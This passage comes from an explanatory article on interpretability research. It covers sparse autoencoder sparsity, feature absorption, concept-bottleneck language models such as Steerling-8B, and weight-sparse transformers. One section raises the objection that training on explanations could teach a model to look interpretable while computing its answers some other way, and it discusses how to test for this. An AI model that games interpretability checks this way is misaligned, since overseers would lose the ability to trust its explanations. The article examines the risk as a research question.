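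A smaller experiment shows how this mixing arises. It used five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. The latents for the other four features each came to include a small part of the first. With too few active latents to represent everything, the SAE reduced its error by including part of the first feature whenever one of the other four was present.

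When the correlation was negative, the latents picked up a negative amount of the correlated feature instead. This may matter more in language, where most topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a "French poetry" latent might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with that latent would then push the model away from Harry Potter, or in a direction that has no meaning to the model.

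Starting training with L0 too high is easier to correct than starting with it too low. When L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still found the right features, but when it was raised from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure:

c = average of |cosine similarity| over all pairs of decoder directions.

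Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, which raises c. In the artificial data, c was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Near that value, small sets of latents were also most useful for classifying text. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the authors conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

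The evidence for a single correct value is weaker. In one Gemma layer, c was almost flat over a wide range, and the paper recommends it mainly for ruling out values that are too low. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, points to lower values. In its tests on Gemma-2-2B, single latents that detect a word's first letter were most accurate at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. The two studies used different SAEs and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the best L0 seems to depend on what a researcher wants the latents for.

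### Feature absorption

Features correlate most strongly when one implies the other. The word "short" starts with S, so a model that represents both facts will always have both features active on that word. If "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1), then the activation for "sun" is (1, 0) and the activation for "short" is (1, 1).

| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
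|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Active on "sun" | First only | First only |
| Active on "short" | Both | Second only |
| "sun" after clamping the first latent at 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "short" after clamping the first latent at 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words exactly, but the absorbing one uses one fewer active latent on "short", so training for sparsity leads to it. The first latent's encoder vector becomes (1, −1), which gives a score of 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short", but its decoder direction still looks like a perfect "starts with S" feature.

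Suppose a researcher wants to remove "starts with S" and clamps the first latent at zero. The edit works on both words if the latents are separate, but only on "sun" if they are absorbing, because the first latent was already off for "short". The information about S is then in the second latent, where the researcher has no reason to look. Clamping that latent at zero would remove the S along with everything else about "short".

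Chanin and colleagues called this "feature absorption" and reproduced it with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate where both occurred, and the specific feature's latent included the general feature's direction. The SAE still recovered the other two features. They also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this setting, so longer training would not remove it.

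The main example from a real model is an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085 activated on variants of that word. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

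To check whether the model used this information, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and ablated individual latents. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it, the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore relying on the S information inside a latent that anyone would label "short".

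Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. At higher L0, however, the first-letter latents also responded to many words without the letter. No SAE's latents matched the linear probe.

The measure probably underestimates absorption. It counts a case only if the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect in the ablation test, so it misses features that several latents absorb together. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, and it is less clear how often absorption affects looser concepts such as deception.

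### Feature splitting

Absorption leaves gaps in a general latent, while feature splitting replaces it with several narrower ones. One SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined had a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L", but none for both.

Splitting a concept across two latents is often harmless, since both are easy to recognise and a researcher can use them together. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by checking whether a classifier improves noticeably when it can use one more latent. They found more splits at lower L0.

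Splitting makes it harder to know what a larger dictionary adds. Bussmann and colleagues cite a study by Leask and colleagues (2025) in which an SAE was doubled in size and only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, using fewer active latents.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Sparsity is supposed to produce latents that people can understand, and many researchers assume that such latents are also good for controlling a model. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are, using 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five SAE architectures (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Gated) and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. Every SAE had about 16,000 latents and read the residual stream at one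 middle layer.

A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the latent. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents per SAE.

To score steering, the researchers took 100 of those latents and added each one's decoder direction to the residual stream while the model answered ordinary instructions. They tried six strengths, chose the best on five instructions and measured the result on five others. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

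score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores 0.

The researchers then checked whether the more interpretable SAE in each pair also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 for Qwen. It was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the architectures, but −0.20 for Gated SAEs.

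Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little influence on the output obscured a stronger relationship, so they looked for latents that change the model's confidence. By default, they measured confidence as −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, this value drops from 0.69 to 0.11, a change of −0.59. They ranked latents by the size of the change in either direction, tried several groups of high-ranking latents and kept the best group for each SAE.

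| Latents used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by an earlier method, the output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection at least doubled the steering score on every model, although the best average was only 0.4 out of 2. The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Compared directly with the output score's results in the table, the average improvement is about 30%. Keeping the best of several groups may also inflate the new method's results somewhat.

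After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results by L0 were:

| L0 | Correlation before selection | Correlation after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation at an L0 of 50 before selection is clearly different from zero. Interpretability was a better guide to steering among sparse SAEs than among less sparse ones, but the table doesn't show that sparse SAEs steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that steering may not need a low L0.

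Wang and colleagues show that an SAE's average interpretability poorly predicts how well its most powerful latents will steer. They also conclude that interpretability may be irrelevant or even harmful for the latents that steer best, but their data don't establish this. After selection, the steering score came from a small group of latents, while the interpretability score was still the same average over the SAE's latents, so it doesn't show whether the selected latents were hard to interpret.

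### Making something else sparse

Two newer kinds of SAE keep the limit on active latents but change what else training rewards. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, are named after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first group must rebuild the activation without help from the rest. The first two groups must then do so together, and so on up to the full dictionary. If x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

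sum over m of ‖x − x̂(m)‖²,

where m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 in the experiments on Gemma-2-2B.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains only the "starts with S" latent. If that latent is inactive on "short", the first group reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2. If it is active, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is 1. Absorption still means one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now raises the first group's error from 1 to 2.

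At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needed an average of one latent per letter, while the standard SAE needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. This seems a good trade for most purposes, and the results confirm that reconstruction error is a poor way to rank SAEs. However, the evaluation relied on automated measures, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

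Matryoshka SAEs still describe activations one place at a time. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, made the connections between latents sparse as well. They trained one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, with 32 latents active in each. Between them lie 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible connections per token. Each has a slope J, which measures how much an output latent changes when an input latent rises slightly. The loss adds a penalty on these slopes:

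loss = input error + output error + (λ / 32²) × sum of |J|.

A person can follow a step if the "Texas" and "capital" latents supply nearly all of the input to the "Austin" latent, but not if all 32 input latents each supply a little. A transcoder's loss does not reward concentrating the contributions in a few latents, because each transcoder latent reads the whole input activation rather than a few input features.

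On Pythia-410m, a small research model, the penalty removed most of the large slopes, while reconstruction became only slightly worse and automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. A slope only describes small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested lowering input latents by 1, when a typical activation was 2.5. The slopes correctly predicted the size of the effect for 97.7% of pairs. Training the two SAEs took about twice as long as training one standard SAE. The method also covers only one MLP at a time, leaves out attention, and in its first version doesn't support the MLP design in most recent models.

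A weight of zero removes a connection on every input, whereas a small slope gives information about only one token. The sparse weight decomposition by Yan and colleagues produces these zeros by approximating an existing model's matrices, while OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are trained with them.

| Method | What it makes sparse | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Activations, at several dictionary sizes | How latents in different layers connect |
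| Jacobian SAE | Activations and the connections across one MLP | Attention, and paths through several layers |
| Sparse weight decomposition | Weights in a copy of the model | Whether the copy computes in the same way as the original |

### Meaning and causal role

A low L0 guarantees that an explanation has few parts, but not that those parts reflect anything the model has learned. Readable latents are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Farnik and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs get roughly the same automated interpretability scores on a transformer with random weights as on a trained one. A random transformer has learned nothing, so the readable patterns must come from somewhere else, such as the text itself. Sparse connections distinguish trained models from random ones better, since Farnik and colleagues found many more of them in trained models,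 especially with the Jacobian penalty.

Sparsity guarantees even less about a latent's causal role, which researchers can establish only by intervening. They also have to check inputs where the latent is inactive. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a small model of children's stories, and one with 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name had absorbed it. Someone who clamped this "female words" latent at zero to remove gender would not remove it for "Lily". A linear probe for gender on the edited activations could reveal this if the test set included that name.

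## How can a language model be trained to predict through named concepts?

To build a concept bottleneck, developers first list the concepts, then train the model to make its predictions from them. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers name the latents only after training.

Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea for classifiers. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, the model has two parts:

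c = φ(x)

y = ψ(c)

The first part, φ, scores how strongly each named concept is present in the input x. The second part, ψ, predicts the answer y from those scores alone. Suppose a classifier judges film reviews using two concepts, "praises the acting" and "finds the film too long", with

y = 2 × acting − 3 × too long.

A review with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, which is slightly positive. If a user sees that the reviewer never complained about the length, they can set the second score to 0, and the prediction rises to 1.8. Training such a model requires concept labels for every example, because one loss compares the scores with those labels. Another loss compares the prediction with the right answer.

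This is a strict bottleneck, since information about the review reaches the output only through the two scores. Such a bottleneck is too restrictive for writing text, because a language model has to choose "Copenhagen" over "Stockholm", close brackets and conjugate verbs, and no practical list of concepts covers all of this. Ismail and colleagues (2024) therefore gave generative models a second channel of unlabelled units to carry whatever the named concepts miss. They added a loss that pushes the directions of the two channels towards right angles, so that the second would not repeat the first.

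Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They used ChatGPT to define concepts for particular datasets, such as world affairs, sport, business and technology for a collection of news articles. Madsen and colleagues consider the resulting labels high-quality but far too narrow for a model that has to write about any topic. For Steerling-8B, they needed a much longer list of concepts and labelled text on the scale of a whole training corpus.

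### Where the labels come from

The team built the concept list with a pipeline called Atlas. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model, tagged each of 44 million short passages with about 10 to 15 free-form tags. Removing duplicates left 14 million tags, which the team grouped by meaning into 80,000 clusters. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. Finally, they trained a smaller model to assign the resulting labels to any passage and ran it on about 11 billion passages.

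The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 describe content, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". Roughly 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and 8 cover topics relevant to alignment. Few of the labels are therefore dedicated to debiasing or safety auditing.

The labels are also noisy. Mistral-Small-3.1 rated how well they fit their passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a tangential connection and 3 a clear one. The original tags, which it had written itself, averaged 3.62. The labels assigned by the smaller model, the kind Steerling trained on, averaged 2.94. Because Mistral-Small-3.1 also wrote the tags, these ratings are not independent. Human ratings of small samples of tags and concepts were about 0.4 points higher.

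A fluent name could still hide a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest

lift = P(w | c) / P(w).

If "ballot" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages with a label and 0.01% of all words, its lift for that label is 20. Nine annotators saw word lists based on lift for 100 concepts and tried to name each concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and judged the list borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

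In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names taken from similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the naming procedure works, though 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the list. The study compared names with lists of words and did not involve Steerling's own variables, so it did not test whether the variable called "politics" inside the model stands for politics, which depends on the training.

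### A model that fills in blanks

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in blanks, while most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model predicts the originals. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position where it is most confident, and repeats this until the block is full. The prediction for each token can use everything in its own block and earlier blocks, but nothing in later ones.

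Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the mask gives the model a familiar way to represent missing information. A researcher can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a mask. Blanking out a word in an ordinary model's input may create text unlike its training data, which makes the model's output hard to interpret. Concepts also tend to span several tokens, and a model that fills in a block of tokens can vary where in the block it expresses them. However, the concept module does not depend on diffusion, and the team also attached it to left-to-right models in its scaling experiments.

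### Inside the concept module

The transformer has 32 layers and ends with an activation h of 4,096 numbers at each position. An ordinary model would pass h directly to the output layer. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h̄ = known + unknown + residual

The known part comes from the 33,732 named concepts. A small network reads h and gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has its own learned vector. The module multiplies every vector by its activation and adds up the results. The unknown part works in the same way with 101,196 concepts that have no labels. Whatever is left over is the residual:

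residual = h − known − unknown.

The output layer is linear, so each part makes a separate contribution to a token's logit. If W is the output layer's vector for that token,

logit = known · W + unknown · W + residual · W.

For an example in two dimensions, let h be (2.0, 1.1), and let the vector W for the token "vote" be (2, 1). Suppose three concepts are active:

| Part | Activation × concept vector | Added to the activation | Contribution to "vote" |
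|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (known) | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| Formal tone (known) | 0.5 × (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| Concept 7 (unknown) | 0.8 × (0.5, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Residual | | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.4 |
| Total | | (2.0, 1.1) | 5.1 |

The politics concept contributes 3.6 of the logit's 5.1. If a user sets its activation to 0 and changes nothing else, the logit falls to exactly 1.5. To explain a whole passage, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions over all the tokens.

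The module still has superposition by the definition used so far, because nearly 135,000 concept vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions have to overlap. The researchers argue that it avoids superposition because every concept has its own vector, but editing one concept can still disturb others that overlap with it. The module's advantage is that its vectors are parameters anyone can look up, whereas an SAE has to estimate its directions from activations.

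Storing a separate vector of 4,096 numbers for each unknown concept would take too much memory, so the model builds all of these vectors from the same 256 learned directions. This limits their sum to a 256-dimensional part of the space, however many unknown concepts are active. At Steerling's size, sharing directions makes the storage for the vectors roughly 15 times smaller. In a test at about 1 billion parameters, it didn't hurt performance, but more of the output came from the residual.

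### What the losses reward

Four losses, with equal weights, shape the main training run:

loss = language modelling + concept + reconstruction + independence.

The language-modelling loss rewards correct predictions of the masked tokens. The concept loss rewards activations that match the Atlas labels. These labels apply to whole passages, so they do not tell the model which tokens express a concept. The module therefore combines a concept's activations over the masked tokens of a passage into the probability that it appears at least once:

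p = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. If the passage has the label, the loss is −log 0.784 = 0.24, and if it doesn't, the loss is −log 0.216 = 1.53. When the label is present, one strongly active token is enough to make the loss low, even if it's the wrong token. The loss also treats a missing label as an absent concept, although Atlas only marks concepts as present. If the annotator misses a concept, training pushes down the model's activations for it.

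The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to supply whatever the labels leave out. If the passage in the example has both labels, the ideal known part is (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1), which leaves a target of (1.0, 0.1) for the unknown part. The actual unknown part was (0.4, 0.8), so the squared error is 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85.

This half of the module closely resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), although it reconstructs only part of the activation. The reconstruction loss adjusts only the unknown head (the network and vectors that produce the unknown part) and does not change the transformer. Anyone who wants to know what concept 7 means has to label it after training, with the same difficulties as for an SAE latent. Steerling therefore combines named concepts, which shape the transformer during training, with something close to a post-hoc dictionary for the rest.

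The independence loss penalises covariance, a measure of whether the known and unknown parts tend to rise and fall together. Covariance detects only linear relationships. If the known part takes the values −1, 0 and 1 while the unknown part takes 1, 0 and 1, the covariance is zero, even though the first determines the second. Madsen and colleagues consider a linear measure sufficient because the output layer adds the parts linearly. That is reasonable for dividing up a logit, but zero covariance doesn't show that the unknown part contains no information about the named concepts.

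Three further measures push the model to use its concepts. One is teacher forcing, which replaces the known part with the version that follows from the labels, because the predicted activations are unreliable early in training. The probability of a replacement starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 over the first half of the main run. It reaches 0 in mid-training, a shorter run on another 150 billion tokens, because no labels are available when people use the model.

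Residual dropout randomly removes some of the residual during training, which discourages the model from relying on it. The dropout rate was 0.1 in the main run and 0.3 in mid-training. Mid-training also limited each token to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones. Each token's explanation therefore has at most 160 concepts and a residual, which is far fewer than thousands but still a lot to read.

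In four short phases of mid-training, the team prepared the model for steering by adding a concept's vector to the transformer's activations and training with two more losses. One loss rewarded the concept module for detecting that concept, and the other rewarded the model for giving high probability to the concept's high-lift words. The team switched off the main run's interpretability losses during these phases.

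### Is it a bottleneck?

Putting the equations for the module together gives

h̄ = known + unknown + (h − known − unknown) = h.

The output layer receives the same activation as it would without the module. Madsen and colleagues state this identity when they discuss the residual. Unless someone edits a concept, removing the whole module from the trained model would not change the text it produces.

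The decomposition is therefore exact whatever the concepts mean. If we replace the politics vector in the example with an arbitrary one, (0, 2), politics contributes 1.8 to "vote" instead of 3.6, and the residual becomes (2.1, −2.0), which contributes 2.2. The total is still 1.8 − 0.5 + 1.6 + 2.2 = 5.1. Renaming the concept would change none of these numbers. An SAE with its error term has the same property.

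Teacher forcing does not always limit the information that reaches the output layer. It can also apply to the unknown part, replacing it with its training target, h minus the labelled known part. When the model replaces both parts at once, the replacements sum to h by definition. At the start of training, both replacement probabilities are 1, so the output layer can work with an ordinary activation.

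The term "bottleneck" is misleading when applied to Steerling's text generation, because the constraint comes from training. It comes especially from residual dropout, which makes the sum differ from h and penalises the model if its concepts can't make up the difference. The concept loss also trains the transformer to arrange its activations so that a small network can detect the named concepts. An SAE trained on a finished model can't affect how that model arranges its activations.

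The team tried a strict bottleneck, which has no residual, in a model of about 1 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a text, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the same model with a residual. Random guessing scores 0.25, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over chance, and the team kept the residual.

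This seems to conflict with the post that announced the model, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which reports that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But that test removed the residual from a finished 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained with it, sometimes with part of it missing, while the smaller model was trained entirely without one. The residual may matter more for learning than for answering benchmark questions afterwards. Multiple-choice questions are also less demanding than writing, because a model can rank four endings correctly even when its activation is too distorted for it to write well.

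### How much do the concepts explain?

Since the total is always exact, the informative quantity is the size of the residual. Madsen and colleagues measure it with a concept contribution score:

score = (|known · W| + |unknown · W|) / (|known · W| + |unknown · W| + |residual · W|).

They average it over predictions on text that they kept out of training. It is one of four interpretability metrics:

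| Metric | After the main run | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The contribution score adds up absolute values, so concept contributions that cancel each other out still raise the score. A score of 0.876 therefore does not mean that concepts supply 87.6% of every logit. Suppose the known part contributes +3, the unknown part −2 and the residual +0.5. The score is 5 / 5.5 = 0.91, but the logit is only 1.5, and the residual supplies a third of it.

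The residual can also decide which word the model chooses while the score stays high. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits:

| Token | Concepts | Residual | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 10 | +1 | 11 | 0.91 |
| "nurse" | 10 | −1 | 9 | 0.91 |

The model prefers "doctor" by about 7 to 1, entirely because of the residual. A better test is to remove the residual and check whether the model's choices change. Guide Labs found that this had only a small effect on benchmarks, which is more reassuring than the score. A stronger version of the test would compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens on ordinary text, with and without the residual.

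The score also doesn't show how much of the output comes from named concepts, because the paper reports it only for known and unknown concepts combined. In the example with +3 and −2, the score would be the same if the known part contributed nothing and the unknown part contributed 5. In the test with 1 billion parameters, storing a full vector for every unknown concept raised the score from about 0.80 to 0.90. Since this change affected only the unknown concepts, a high score is weak evidence that most of the output comes from named ones.

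The concept loss is even harder to interpret because it is an average over all 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. When the team evaluated the Atlas annotator, it assigned about 8.3 labels per passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8.3 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002. The announcement reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. This is the probability that Steerling ranks a true case above a false one (50% is chance). The detector clearly works, but it can still raise many false alarms because so many concepts are absent from each passage.

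The independence loss has no fixed scale, so its values are useful only for comparison. It rose by 85% during instruction tuning, which trained the model to answer requests. This means the known and unknown parts overlapped more after tuning, even though the contribution score had improved. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where the user's message and the reply can differ more than neighbouring passages in a document.

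Known concept alignment comes closest to testing whether a concept's vector matches its name. The researchers list the tokens whose logits the vector raises most, and Mistral-Small-3.1 rates how well these tokens match the concept's name and description. A rating of 4 means the tokens match with minor noise, and 3 means a significant number are off topic. Steerling's average of about 3.8 is respectable, but an average can hide many poor matches among 33,732 concepts.

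### Concept leakage

A vector can favour the right tokens and still carry information its label doesn't cover. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) described this problem, concept leakage, which can occur because an activation is a number rather than a yes or no. In the earlier example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender, the activation could be 0.9 for texts about women and 0.7 for texts about men. Both values correctly indicate sport. If the sports vector adds 5 to the logit of "she" at an activation of 1, the difference of 0.2 raises that logit by 1, which makes "she" about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other tokens.

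The language-modelling loss encourages this leakage because information about gender helps to predict pronouns. Residual dropout may encourage it further, because the model does better if its concepts can supply the information lost when part of the residual is missing. The team blocks the language-modelling loss from adjusting the unknown head, so the lost information would naturally go into the named concepts. A rising contribution score could therefore reflect better concepts or more leakage.

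Guide Labs' main defence is teacher forcing, which replaces the model's predicted activations with labels of 0 or 1 during training. Sports texts about women and about men then both get a sports activation of 1, so the activation no longer differs between them. Koh and colleagues had gone further by training the later part of the model only on true labels. Madsen and colleagues rejected this because a model never trained on its own predictions would be unprepared for use.

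Another test, with a 1-billion-parameter model, provides evidence that replacement helps. Known concept alignment rose to about 3.7 when the probability of replacement stayed at 0.5 or above, but stalled near 2.6 when the probability fell to 0. Performance on language tasks was the same in both cases, so it can't be used to detect when concepts lose their meaning. In the full model, alignment stayed at about 3.8 after mid-training had phased out teacher forcing, so the effect of the early supervision seems to last.

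None of the four metrics measures leakage directly. The independence loss compares the known part as a whole with the unknown part, so it can't detect information about gender in the "sports" activation if both are named concepts. The alignment metric is based on the most strongly promoted tokens, so it would miss a small effect on pronouns. A more direct test would be to train a linear probe to predict gender from the "sports" activation alone, using only texts about sport. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the activation contains information about gender as well as sport.

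### Can training teach a model to look interpretable?

A more general objection to training on explanations is that a model rewarded for good explanations may learn to produce them without changing how it reaches its answers. Steerling's design allows this. The transformer could compute the next token and separately learn which labels Atlas would give the passage. Its concept activations would then accurately describe the text's topic but explain little about why the model chose a particular word.

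The architecture includes the concept vectors in the sum that produces the output, so editing an activation has a predictable effect on every logit. The concepts are therefore connected to the output, unlike a list of topics printed beside the text. This isn't evidence that they played a role in the earlier computation, because the identity h̄ = h also holds for arbitrary vectors.

Madsen and colleagues' best evidence is known concept alignment, which they include because no loss in the main run trained it directly. The concept loss trained the module to detect when politics was present, and the language-modelling loss trained the model to predict tokens. Neither required the politics vector to promote words such as "vote". One of the steering losses later rewarded something very similar by pushing the model towards each concept's high-lift words. But alignment was already 3.73 before that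 training and 3.77 after mid-training, so the steering loss can explain little of it. The result is therefore evidence that the vectors acquired suitable meanings without direct training on the test.

An experiment at the end of the main run suggests that the transformer was not already computing with the concept vectors. Madsen and colleagues added these vectors to the activations in the transformer's earlier layers and checked whether the concept module responded. It often failed to respond for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third of these never became active, no matter how strongly the vectors were added. If the transformer had already been computing with these directions, adding them should have activated the concepts more easily. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's lack of training on such edits, which the steering losses then provided. The later improvement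 shows that the model can learn to respond to a concept vector, but it is poor evidence that the transformer had been using the vector in its ordinary computation.

To test the objection properly, researchers would need to examine behaviour that the losses never rewarded, preferably on text unlike the training data. They could alter a prompt, predict from the named concepts alone how the answer should change, and compare that prediction with the model's new answer.

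### What happens before the concepts

Steerling can also indicate which parts of a prompt influenced an output. It uses Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes each prompt token's vector from the mask's to the real token's and adds up the effect on the logit. This calculation is post-hoc, although training on masks gives it a better starting point than in most models. For a third kind of explanation, Steerling searches an index of its training text for passages similar to the output, though Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those passages caused the output.

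The concept module does not explain what happens in the 32 transformer layers before it. Given the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the module might show that a concept for US state capitals raised the logit of "Austin". It would not show whether the model had first identified Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, because that step happens before the module reads the activation. To find out, a researcher would need circuit tracing or another post-hoc method, or a model whose earlier layers are also readable.

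## How can a model be trained so that its circuits are small enough to read?

A concept bottleneck leaves the layers before it as hard to read as those of any other model, partly because they have so many connections. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream, so even a simple behaviour can depend on thousands of small contributions. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, which lack nearly all of these connections.

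### Training with few weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2, and most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
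|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| After the update | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| After zeroing | 0.79 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

Weight 3 has replaced weight 2. This can happen because training still calculates updates for weights that are currently zero, so new connections can form. Each model starts with all its weights, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

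A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept that is spread over hundreds of residual channels (the individual entries of the residual stream). Training therefore favours storing each concept in only a few channels. The researchers could also widen the residual stream without adding nonzero weights, which gives the model more channels in which to store concepts separately.

The researchers also made activations mildly sparse, allowing 1 in 4 to be nonzero at most points in the network. This improved the trade-off between good predictions and small circuits, but making activations much sparser worsened it. They kept one part of the model dense, a table that predicts the next token from the current token alone, so that the sparse weights didn't need to store common pairs of tokens.

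### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a sparse model has far more connections than one behaviour needs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

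For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit in the model that could do it. A circuit is made of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one therefore makes a circuit of 3 nodes and 2 edges.

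The search gives each node a mask m, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes:

activation used = m × actual activation + (1 − m) × average activation.

The average comes from the training text, and the same masks apply to every prompt and token. The search then minimises

task loss + c × number of nodes kept,

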